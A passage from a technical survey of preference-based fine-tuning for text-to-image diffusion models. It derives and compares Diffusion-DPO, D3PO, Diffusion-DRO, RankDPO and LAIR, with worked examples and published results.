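The number $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to one. It does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the optimal policy. Solving its formula for the reward gives the implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus the constant $\beta \log Z(c)$. Nobody can calculate this constant, because $Z(c)$ is a sum over every possible image, but it cancels in a comparison of two images for the same prompt. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

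$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l \mid c)}\right)$$

Up to this point the algebra is exact. To get around the missing probability of the finished image, Wallace and colleagues make three changes.

The first step is to define the reward on the whole path of noisy images, $x_{0:T}$, and apply the KL penalty to that path. The divergence between two models' paths is never smaller than the divergence between their finished images, so the new penalty is at least as strict as the old one. The loss now contains the log-ratio of two path probabilities, which is a sum of $T$ log-ratios, one per denoising step.

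Calculating all $T$ terms for every pair would be too slow, as $T$ is usually 1,000. The sum equals $T$ times the average term, so training can pick one random step and multiply its term by $T$. This requires moving the average outside the function $-\log \sigma$. That function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the result is at least as large as the original loss. Training minimises this upper bound.

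The remaining difficulty is that there is no practical way to sample the denoising paths that would have ended in a particular image. Wallace and colleagues approximate them by running the process forwards, adding noise to the finished image. For Gaussian steps, the log-ratios then reduce to differences in squared denoising error. Let $\Delta_w$ be the new model's error on the preferred image minus the frozen copy's error, at the same step and with the same noise, and let $\Delta_l$ be the same difference for the rejected image. The final loss is

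$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(-B(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

The multiplier $B$ combines $\beta$, $T$ and a constant weight. A training example needs only two finished images, a prompt and a label, so the method works with an existing dataset even if nobody recorded how its images were made.

### One pair, worked through

At the start of training, the new model and the frozen copy are identical, so both differences are zero. The modelled probability that the preferred image is chosen is therefore 0.50, and the loss is 0.69.

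Suppose that after some training the new model's error on the winner is 0.0002 below the frozen copy's and its error on the loser is 0.0001 above it. With $B = 5{,}000$, the margin is

$$-5000 \times (-0.0002 - 0.0001) = 1.5$$

The modelled preference is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$ and the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$. The pair's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the modelled preference, so it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. Pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels have the most influence, including pairs that a user labelled by mistake.

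A large multiplier $B$ keeps the model close to the frozen copy, because tiny changes in error are enough to make the loss small. Wallace and colleagues found that values from 2,000 to 5,000 worked well, and they used 5,000 for SDXL. With $B = 500$, the same margin would require changes ten times as large as with 5,000.

### Human evaluation on SDXL

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on the untied pairs and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare the fine-tuned model's images with the original's. The workers chose which image in each pair they preferred given the prompt, which was more visually appealing regardless of the prompt, and which fitted the prompt better. Five people answered each question, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model won on the first question, general preference.

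| Opponent | PartiPrompts (1,632 prompts) | HPSv2 prompts (3,200 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| SDXL with its refiner | 69% | 64% |

The refiner is a second network that improves details such as faces. It brings the full system to 6.6 billion parameters, compared with 3.5 billion for the fine-tuned model alone. On PartiPrompts, the fine-tuned model won about as often on visual appeal and prompt alignment as on general preference.

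The improvement is real, but these figures are the share of prompts each model won by majority vote, not its share of individual votes. Majority voting enlarges small differences. If each worker had independently chosen the fine-tuned model's image 61% of the time, that model would have won about 70% of the prompts.

The gain also reflects a taste for the vivid colours, high contrast and dramatic lighting that the fine-tuned model produces. Wallace and colleagues note that some people prefer quieter scenes. Workers also preferred the fine-tuned model for image editing. When both models edited the same 100 photographs according to written instructions, workers chose the fine-tuned model's version 65% of the time and the original model's 24%, with the rest tied.

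The derivation implies that the fine-tuned generator is also a reward model, and Wallace and colleagues tested this. They added noise to both images in a pair at ten random levels and predicted that the user had chosen the one with the higher implicit reward. On the Pick-a-Pic validation set, these predictions were right 72.0% of the time for the fine-tuned SDXL, compared with 64.2% for PickScore. The figure was 60.8% for the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the quality of the implicit reward depends heavily on the generator.

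### Uneven steps and a fixed reference

Diffusion-DPO picks the denoising step uniformly at random and applies the same multiplier at every step. Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward in ten ranges of steps, using 500 image pairs for each, and found that its size varied greatly and was smallest early in generation. With a uniform loss, the model therefore learns less from the early steps, which settle the layout, than from the later ones, which fill in texture. They correct for this by sampling the early steps more often and increasing the multiplier there.

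Kang and colleagues also argue that a permanently frozen reference model restricts what the new model can learn. Replacing the reference with the current version of the new model every 32 updates ruined the pictures, because the reference soon stopped being a good generator. They therefore update the reference only until its estimated distance from the original model reaches a limit, and then freeze it.

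Together, the changes raised Diffusion-DPO's win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, averaged across five automatic scores. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which does not compare winning images with losing ones, reached 76.8%. It therefore achieved most of the benefit on this small model, as measured by these scores.

### Choices collected during training

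The images in a fixed dataset usually come from other models. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* describes D3PO, a method in which people judge the current model's own images during training. After each round, the updated model becomes the reference for the next.

D3PO treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_i$ consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The action $a_i$ is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the Gaussian from which the sampler draws it. A person can't sensibly judge a half-finished picture, so D3PO assumes that if someone prefers the final image, every step that led to it was better than the corresponding step for the other image. This resembles giving every move in a won chess game credit for the win. The loss at step $i$ is

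$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^w \mid s_i^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^w \mid s_i^w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i^l \mid s_i^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^l \mid s_i^l)}\right)$$

The derivation is the same as for DPO, except that the expected future reward of a step replaces the reward of a finished image. The step probabilities are exact because the method uses the paths that produced the two pictures. With 20 denoising steps, one choice provides 20 training examples. Updating one step at a time also saves memory, since processing the whole path at once would take more than 100 gigabytes.

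The normalising constant cancels less reliably here. In the exact solution it depends on the state, and the published formula leaves it out. Two images that start from the same noise share their first state, so the constant cancels there. Their later states differ, so it cancels only approximately.

For prompt alignment, 16 people compared two images for each of 4,000 prompts in every one of ten rounds. Other raters then compared four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 300 prompts. They favoured D3PO's images 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for the reward-weighted method of Lee and colleagues, 14.7% for the original model and 11% for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images.

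A separate experiment tested how much is lost by recording only which image is better. A program chose between images according to file size or aesthetic score, and D3PO was trained only on the choices. It did nearly as well as methods that received the numbers themselves. Unlike human choices, though, the program's choices were perfectly consistent.

D3PO also reduced deformities in pictures of hands, but it used yes-or-no labels converted into pairs. The researchers marked deformed images and assumed that every unmarked image was better than every marked one. They did not rank images within either group.

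### The winner may still be a bad picture

The main objection to pairwise feedback is that it lacks an absolute standard. Wu and colleagues argue that a choice between two excellent images may teach the model little, while a choice between two poor ones gives it nothing worth imitating. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows examples from Pick-a-Pic in which the winning image has implausible details or unnatural colours. A tie is no more informative, since both images could be good or both could be bad.

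The Diffusion-DPO loss has the same limitation because it depends only on the difference between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$. In the worked example, the model denoised the winner better and the loser worse than the frozen copy did. Suppose instead that the error rose by 0.0001 on the winner and by 0.0004 on the loser. The margin would again be 1.5 and the loss 0.20, but the model would have become worse at denoising both images. Since denoising error stands in for probability, both images would in effect have become less likely, and the loss does not determine which other images become more likely instead.

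Training can also raise the error on the loser without limit, but it can't lower the error on the winner below zero. This follows from the formula, and it doesn't show how often training makes both images less likely.

The results on SDXL are the best evidence that the objection has limits. SDXL 1.0 was already better than the models that made the Pick-a-Pic images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images made it worse, even at low learning rates, but Diffusion-DPO improved it by using both the winning and losing images from each pair. Training on pairs can therefore improve a model even when both images are worse than what it already makes.

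Moving in that direction may not improve images in every respect. When Chen and colleagues applied Diffusion-DPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator, its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.70, but its score on DeQA, a model that rates technical image quality, fell from 4.09 to 3.96.

### Learning from 500 selected images

Wu and colleagues respond with Diffusion-DRO (Diffusion Denoising Ranking Optimization). The method learns from selected examples and aims to rank them above the model's current output. Despite its name, it doesn't require anyone to put several images in order.

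The researchers scored the Pick-a-Pic training images with HPSv2 and kept the top 500. During training, the model also generates a new sample for comparison. Let $I_{\mathrm{sel}}$ be how much better the model denoises a selected image than the frozen copy does, and let $I_{\mathrm{own}}$ be the same quantity for the new sample, taking the current model's noise prediction as the correct answer. The loss is

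$$\max\big(-0.001,\; I_{\mathrm{own}} - I_{\mathrm{sel}}\big)$$

The loss falls as the model gets better at denoising the selected images. It stops changing once $I_{\mathrm{sel}}$ exceeds $I_{\mathrm{own}}$ by 0.001, which discourages memorisation of examples the model has already learned.

The generated samples may matter less than the method's name suggests. They come from a copy of the model, which Wu and colleagues refresh after every update in the reported experiments. By the published formula, the copy and the model are then identical whenever training calculates a gradient, so $I_{\mathrm{own}}$ contributes no gradient and only affects when the cut-off applies. In this setting, the method is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the selected images with a rule for when to stop.

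The table shows Diffusion-DRO's win rates with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the starting model. The automatic scores use Pick-a-Pic prompts. For the last column, Mechanical Turk workers compared images for 60 HPSv2 prompts, with 35 votes on each.

| Opponent | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP | ImageReward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.8% | 85.2% | 48.4% | 88.6% | 75.0% |
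| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 images | 71.2% | 58.0% | 66.4% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Diffusion-DPO | 78.4% | 83.2% | 41.4% | 84.2% | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 images, then Diffusion-DPO | 64.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% | 56.2% | 56.7% |

Diffusion-DRO easily beat plain Diffusion-DPO on three of the four automatic scores, but much of that lead disappeared once Diffusion-DPO also used the 500 selected images. Among human judges, the 56.7% figure means 34 wins on 60 prompts. If the two methods were equally good, a given one would still win at least 34 almost one time in five. Selecting the images therefore seems to explain more of the improvement than the new loss does.

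The selection also depends on pairwise feedback, because HPSv2, which picked the 500 examples, was trained only on choices between images. Still, the examples give the generator something specific to imitate, which a single pair of poor images does not.

### Pairs built from photographs

Chen and colleagues go further and use photographs, rather than generated images, as their positive examples. They started with 25,096 professional photographs from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. In each one, a program found the most eye-catching region, and an inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of a picture, redrew it. This model was an old one based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the redrawn region was usually worse than the original.

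The photograph counted as the winner of each pair and the damaged copy as the loser, so no one had to compare them. The researchers dropped pairs in which PickScore found little difference. Of the remaining 4,041, they kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScore. The whole process would take about 52 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Training first uses the Diffusion-DRO loss to move the model toward the photographs, then applies Diffusion-DPO to pairs that each contain a photograph and its damaged copy. The two images in each pair differ only in the redrawn region, so the comparison isolates the damage. By contrast, the images in an ordinary Pick-a-Pic pair may differ in subject, layout, colour and style at once.

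The following results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. PickScore values are scaled up by a factor of 100 compared with the earlier table of scores.

| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 5.48 |
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
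| Two stages, 512 photographs and damaged copies | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Two stages, images from Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Two stages, popular AI images from the website Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

With 512 pairs, the method matched or slightly beat Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000. It still depended on human choices, because PickScore, which was used to select the photographs, was trained on more than half a million Pick-a-Pic judgments. Without the filtering and selection, the method still improved on the original model, but its ImageReward score was only 0.22. The large gain on HPSv3 deserves some caution because the photographs come from HPSv3's own dataset.

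The last two rows weaken the case for using photographs specifically. The same recipe worked better on every score with popular AI-generated images, and on every score except DeQA with images from Pick-a-Pic. The automatic scores may partly explain this, since PickScore and ImageReward were trained on judgments of generated images and could give that look higher scores. Even so, the results don't support the idea that generated images are inherently too flawed to use as positive examples. Choosing good images appears to matter more than whether they are photographs.

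The first stage's positive examples improved general appeal more, while the pairs with damaged copies taught the model to avoid visible defects. The first stage alone raised PickScore from 20.65 to 20.87 and DeQA from 3.70 to only 3.75. The pairs alone raised PickScore only to 20.74 but DeQA to 3.93.

The human evidence is limited. Eighteen people compared images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 60 prompts, and overall they preferred the version trained on photographs to both the original model and Diffusion-DPO. That version also did better than the original on drawn images, winning on 11 of 15 anime prompts and 11 of 15 concept-art prompts. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept-art prompts, too few to show a clear difference. When Chen and colleagues ran their two stages on a model already trained with Diffusion-DPO, its automatic scores rose further,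 so examples of good images can add to what a model has learned from human choices.

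## Rankings of several images

A ranking puts three or more images for the same prompt in order from best to worst. Like a choice between two images, it doesn't measure how good each image is on an absolute scale. One ranking gives many pairwise comparisons, but they give less information than the same number of separate comparisons would.

### How much an ordering contains

A ranking of $k$ images without ties implies a preference within each of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. There are $k!$ possible rankings, so one ranking carries at most $\log_2(k!)$ bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

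| Images | Implied pairs | Possible orders | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Ranking four images gives six pairwise comparisons but at most 4.6 bits of information, because there are only 24 possible orders. It gives less if some images are obviously better than others, because part of the order is then predictable.

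The pairs from one ranking aren't independent evidence. Someone who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A beats C. If an annotator wrongly puts the best of nine images last, that one error makes eight of the 36 pairs wrong. All 36 also reflect one person's taste on one occasion, so a developer learns much less from them about users in general than from 36 choices by different people.

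The middle of a ranking is usually less reliable than its ends. If image quality follows a bell curve, most images are close to average, so neighbors in the middle of the ranking differ less. Among eight images drawn from such a curve, the best leads the second by 0.57 standard deviations on average, while the fourth leads the fifth by only 0.31. The smaller the gap, the closer the choice between two images is to a coin toss. A middle image can also be ranked too high or too low, whereas the best can only be ranked too low.

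Annotators can pick only the best and worst images, which spares them from ranking the ones in between. With eight images, those two choices give the preferred image in 13 of the 28 pairs. Xu and colleagues collected such choices for 371 prompts to test their reward model, ImageReward. It identified the annotators' worst image 49.1% of the time and their best image 39.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. PickScore and HPS also identified the worst image more often than the best.

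Ranking should save time as well. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs separately, though the guide cites no measurement. The claim is plausible, because seven well-chosen comparisons are always enough to sort five items. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, also favours ranking because the annotator reads the prompt only once for the whole list. This probably saves less time with images, whose prompts are often short.

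### How annotators ranked images for ImageReward

Trained annotators at a professional labelling company produced the rankings used to train ImageReward. Applicants studied written guidelines and took a test, and only those whose answers agreed well enough with the researchers' and other annotators' were hired. Xu and colleagues selected 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images, from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the resulting images.

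For each prompt, an annotator first chose a category and marked any problems, such as unclear or harmful wording. The annotator then rated every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the prompt and fidelity, and ticked boxes for defects such as malformed bodies or blur. Finally, the annotator dragged the images into five ranked slots, with at most two images in each. The software rejected any order that contradicted the ratings.

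There are too few slots to rank every image separately. With nine images, at least four of the 36 pairs must share a slot, so at most 32 pairs have a winner. After two months, the researchers had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt.

The order also depends partly on the guidelines. When criteria conflicted, annotators were usually supposed to prioritize fidelity and harmlessness over matching the prompt. One annotator ranked each prompt's images and an inspector checked the work, so the rankings are not averages of several people's preferences. In a separate check on 40 prompts, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of image pairs on average.

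To train the reward model, Xu and colleagues split each ranking into pairs and used the Bradley–Terry loss. The model quickly overfitted, so they froze 70% of its transformer layers. Going from about 1,000 to 8,000 training prompts raised its accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%. The test rankings came from annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, so accuracy might be lower on the rest of the data.

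Xu and colleagues used ImageReward, which was trained on these human rankings, to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, backpropagating its score through one randomly chosen late denoising step. On 466 real users' prompts, annotators preferred the new images to the original model's 58.8% of the time. In a similar comparison, the same procedure won 58.4% of the time with ImageReward, 56.9% with PickScore and 52.9% with HPS. PickScore and HPS were trained on users' choices, but the three reward models also differ in their prompts, annotators and network design, so the ranking format may not be the cause of ImageReward's small lead.

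### Splitting the order or modelling it whole

Splitting a ranking into pairs is simple, but the loss then treats the pairs as independent. Suppose images A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Three independent Bradley–Terry choices would have a 13% chance of forming a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. No ranking can contain a cycle, so the pairwise model assigns some probability to impossible outcomes.

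The Plackett–Luce model gives a probability to the whole order. *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as forward selection, in which a person picks the best item, then the best of those left, and so on. At each stage, an image's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. With $r_i$ as the score of the image in place $i$, the probability of the order is

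$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{r_j}}$$

In the example, the image with a score of 2 comes first with probability 0.67. The image with a score of 1 then beats the last one with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. With only two images, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO for language models, also derives a version for rankings. This version replaces each score with the implicit reward, and the unknown constant again cancels. Bai and colleagues (2025) extend it to images as Diffusion-LPO in *Towards Better Optimization For Listwise Preference in Diffusion Models*. They report that Diffusion-LPO beats pairwise DPO methods in image generation, image editing and personalisation.

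The model can also handle incomplete rankings. *Sell It Before You Make It* (2025), on AI-generated shop items, divides the images for a prompt into positive and negative ones. Its loss favours ranking every positive image above every negative one, without requiring an order among the positives.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that rankings also capture relative margins and teach a model an absolute reward scale. The formula doesn't support the claim about an absolute scale because, like the Bradley–Terry model, it depends only on differences between scores. It is also doubtful that a single ranking captures margins, since the ranking is the same whether the winner was slightly or vastly better. A model can infer larger gaps from many rankings if one kind of image wins more consistently, but it can do the same with pairs.

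A ranking may also be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds a correction for uncertainty about the recorded order. The correction uses the order that would give the model the highest loss, which runs from the lowest-scoring item to the highest. With three or more items, this differs from correcting each pair separately.

### RankDPO: weighting the costly mistakes

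A third approach keeps the pairs but gives more weight to those where a mistake matters more. Web search engines have long used this idea, because a bad result in first place does more harm than one in tenth. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) applies this weighting to diffusion models in a method called RankDPO, with weights similar to those Liu and colleagues used for language models.

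In the main ranked datasets for training generators directly, AI models rank the images, so researchers have mostly used AI labels to measure the gains from ranking. Karthik and colleagues argue that collecting rankings from several people would dramatically increase the cost of annotation. Their dataset, Syn-Pic, therefore uses five reward models to rank images from four generators. Diffusion-LPO is a partial exception, since Bai and colleagues build their ranked lists from user feedback.

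Each image in Syn-Pic has a preference score $\phi$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of its comparisons with the other images that it wins, counted over all five reward models. RankDPO converts this score into a gain and the image's place $\tau$ into a discount:

$$G = 2^{\phi} - 1, \qquad D = \log(1 + \tau)$$

The weight of a pair is the difference between the gains multiplied by the difference between the inverse discounts:

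$$w_{ij} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{D_i} - \frac{1}{D_j}\right|$$

With $\Delta_i$ as the change in denoising error on image $i$, as in Diffusion-DPO, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \succ j} w_{ij} \log \sigma\big(-B(\Delta_i - \Delta_j)\big)\Big]$$

The sum covers every pair in which image $i$ ranks above image $j$. Karthik and colleagues write this condition as $i > j$, which must mean that $i$ is preferred to $j$. If $i$ and $j$ were rank numbers, with 1 for the best image, training would favour the worse image in each pair.

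Suppose four images have preference scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the values are as follows.

| Place | Score $\phi$ | Gain $G$ | Discount $D$ | $1/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.61 | 0.62 |

The weight is $0.79 \times 0.82 \approx 0.65$ for the first and last images and $0.20 \times 0.19 \approx 0.04$ for the second and third.

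| Places compared | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.13 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.02 |

Confusing the first image with the last counts about 18 times as much as confusing the second with the third. The three pairs that include the best image have 87% of the total weight. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but changing it would multiply all six weights by the same number and leave these proportions unchanged. The weights stay the same throughout training because they depend on the reward models' ranking, not the generator's current one.

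The three approaches treat these images differently. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes an image's implicit reward up or down at the start of training. The values are calculated from the formulas and scaled so that the best image gets +1.

| Loss | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | +1.00 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Plackett–Luce | +1.00 | +0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
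| RankDPO | +1.00 | −0.02 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Plackett–Luce penalizes the last image most, since it loses at every stage of the selection. RankDPO concentrates on the best image and has little effect on the second. Its small weight on the second and third images also limits the harm when their order is unreliable.

### Rankings against pairs in the RankDPO experiments

After RankDPO training, SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's rose from 0.70 to 0.74. GenEval tests whether images show the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. In a user study on 450 prompts, people preferred RankDPO's images to those of both the original SDXL and SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO.

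Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL with several simpler losses to see how much of the improvement came from ranking, and tested the models on long, detailed prompts. DSG and VQAScore measure how well a picture matches its prompt, using models that answer questions about the picture, and Q-Align rates visual quality.

| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
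| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning on winning images | 76.56 | 85.45 | 0.78 |
| DPO, labels from five reward models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| The same, with gain weights | 79.15 | 87.43 | 0.82 |
| RankDPO | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

RankDPO improved the DSG score by 4.61 points. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of labels accounted for 4.19 of these, the gain weights added 0.31, and the discount by rank added only 0.11. Training with random labels still improved the score by 1.01 points, so some of the improvement came from training on the Syn-Pic images, regardless of how they were ranked.

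The weights appear to help more on VQAScore, where they account for 1.25 of the 3.19 points gained. But VQAScore was one of the five reward models that ordered the training images, so it isn't an independent test. On both scores, most of the weights' benefit came from the gain weights, which depend on the size of the preference scores, and the images' places in the order added very little.

### Diffusion LAIR: using all the scores at once

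Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, make direct use of the scores. Their method, Diffusion LAIR (Listwise Advantage-weighted Implicit Reward), takes a group of $N$ images for one prompt and converts their reward scores $r_i$ into weights that add up to zero:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, not a place in the ranking. For the four scores in the RankDPO example, a temperature of 1 gives weights of +0.11, +0.01, −0.03 and −0.09. A temperature of 0.1 gives +0.70, −0.20, −0.24 and −0.25, so only the highest-scoring image has a positive weight.

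Let $s_i$ be the implicit reward of image $i$, measured by how much better the new model denoises it than the frozen copy does. The loss for one group is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2$$

The first term raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers it for the rest. The second penalises large changes in either direction. Setting the derivative to zero gives a finite target for every image:

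$$s_i^* = \frac{N}{2\lambda} w_i$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss has no such target, because it keeps falling as the margin between winner and loser grows. Diffusion-DPO also allows the model to get worse at denoising every image, while LAIR's targets rule this out by requiring a positive implicit reward for the best image. But LAIR's weights only compare images within a group, so it still promotes the best image in a group when all of them are bad.

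For training data, Wang and colleagues grouped the Pick-a-Pic pairs by prompt and scored every image with PickScore. The table compares LAIR with the original generators and Diffusion-DPO. The first three scores use prompts from the HPSv2 dataset.

| Generator and training | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP score | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, none | 20.79 | 0.099 | 0.350 | 42.42 |
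| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 21.23 | 0.309 | 0.355 | 43.28 |
| SD 1.5, LAIR | 22.07 | 0.838 | 0.367 | 51.44 |
| SDXL, none | 22.59 | 0.865 | 0.382 | 55.05 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 22.95 | 1.082 | 0.388 | 57.23 |
| SDXL, LAIR | 23.03 | 1.130 | 0.391 | 59.16 |

LAIR's gains over Diffusion-DPO are large on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and much smaller on SDXL. InPO, a newer pairwise method, comes closer to LAIR on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an ImageReward score of 0.811. LAIR lowered SDXL's GenEval counting score from 42.81% to 39.69%, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 45.62%.

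All of these tests are automatic, and one of them, PickScore, also supplied LAIR's training signal. LAIR improved on the other scores too, which makes it less likely that the model merely exploited PickScore. However, Diffusion-DPO learned from people's recorded choices and LAIR from a reward model's scores, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from using whole lists.

In a more informative experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the reward information and tested each version on PartiPrompts. They wrote their own implementation of RankDPO because no official code was available.

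| Training | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.24 | 0.165 |
| RankDPO | 21.64 | 0.398 |
| LAIR, order only, with evenly spaced scores | 21.73 | 0.579 |
| LAIR, winner only | 21.94 | 0.780 |
| LAIR, full scores | 21.99 | 0.811 |

The winner alone gave more than 90% of the improvement on both scores. The version with the complete order did worse, even though the order also identifies the winner. This may be because the even spacing treats the step from first to second as no larger than any other, which weakens the push toward the best image. The result depends on how the loss uses the order as well as on how much information the order contains.

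A human ranking also doesn't record how much better one image is than the next, so someone would have to choose those gaps to train on it with this loss. The 1-to-7 ratings that Xu and colleagues collected before each ranking could provide the gaps, but their reward model learned only from the order.

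## Labels and scores produced by AI models

Diffusion LAIR and RankDPO both trained image generators on judgments from AI models. Diffusion LAIR used PickScore's scores, and RankDPO used rankings from five reward models. AI judges come in three kinds, which differ in where their standard for a good image comes from. Reward models learn it from recorded human choices. A vision-language model (VLM) judge relies on written instructions and on what it learned about pictures and text in training. The third kind is the generator itself, which can learn from a small set of human labels and then choose between its own images.

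### Old human judgments applied to new images

Reward models compute their scores in different ways. In PickScore and HPSv2, which build on CLIP, separate networks turn the prompt and the image into vectors, and the score is the scaled similarity of the two. ImageReward processes the prompt and image together before computing a score. HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model (VLM). *PromptEcho* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes UnifiedReward as also being a VLM, fine-tuned on human-annotated data to generate its score as text.

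All five models learned from human labels and can evaluate any number of new images. This is useful because preference data become outdated quickly. Karthik and colleagues point out that people chose between images 512 pixels wide for Pick-a-Pic, while most newer generators make images 1,024 pixels wide. To address this, they created Syn-Pic, which keeps the Pick-a-Pic prompts but replaces the images and the human judges.

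Four generators (SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Cascade and PixArt-Σ) each made one image per prompt, about 240,000 in total. Five models (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward) then scored every image. All but VQAScore were trained on human preferences. VQAScore is the probability that a question-answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

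Each of the five models compares an image with the three others for the same prompt, so every image takes part in 15 comparisons. The table shows an invented example with the number of wins under each model.

| Judge | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MPS | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| PickScore | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| VQAScore | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ImageReward | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
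| Share of 15 comparisons won | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The shares rank the images A, B, C, D, and RankDPO also uses these shares to weight its pairs. Counting wins avoids combining scores that have no common unit. If Karthik and colleagues had averaged the raw scores, ImageReward would have dominated PickScore because its scores vary over a wider range. However, counting wins treats a narrow win the same as a clear one.

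Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved with Syn-Pic even though it had already gone through DPO training on three million human preferences. This shows that reward models can supply a useful signal even after extensive training on human feedback. The result doesn't establish that AI labels are better than human ones, because the images and the loss had also changed.

### Questions derived from the prompt

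A reward model gives a picture a single score, which doesn't show what is wrong with it. A vision-language model (VLM) acting as a judge can instead check whether the picture meets specific requirements. *CompAlign* uses a VLM this way for prompts that place up to six objects in a scene, such as a red bowl on the left and a blue cup on the right.

A program first splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, one for each object. Each question covers whether the object is present, has the right colour or texture, and is in the right place. GPT-4o mini then looks at the image and answers. With $M(q_i, x) = 1$ for a "yes" to question $q_i$ about image $x$, and 0 for a "no", the score is the share of objects that are correct:

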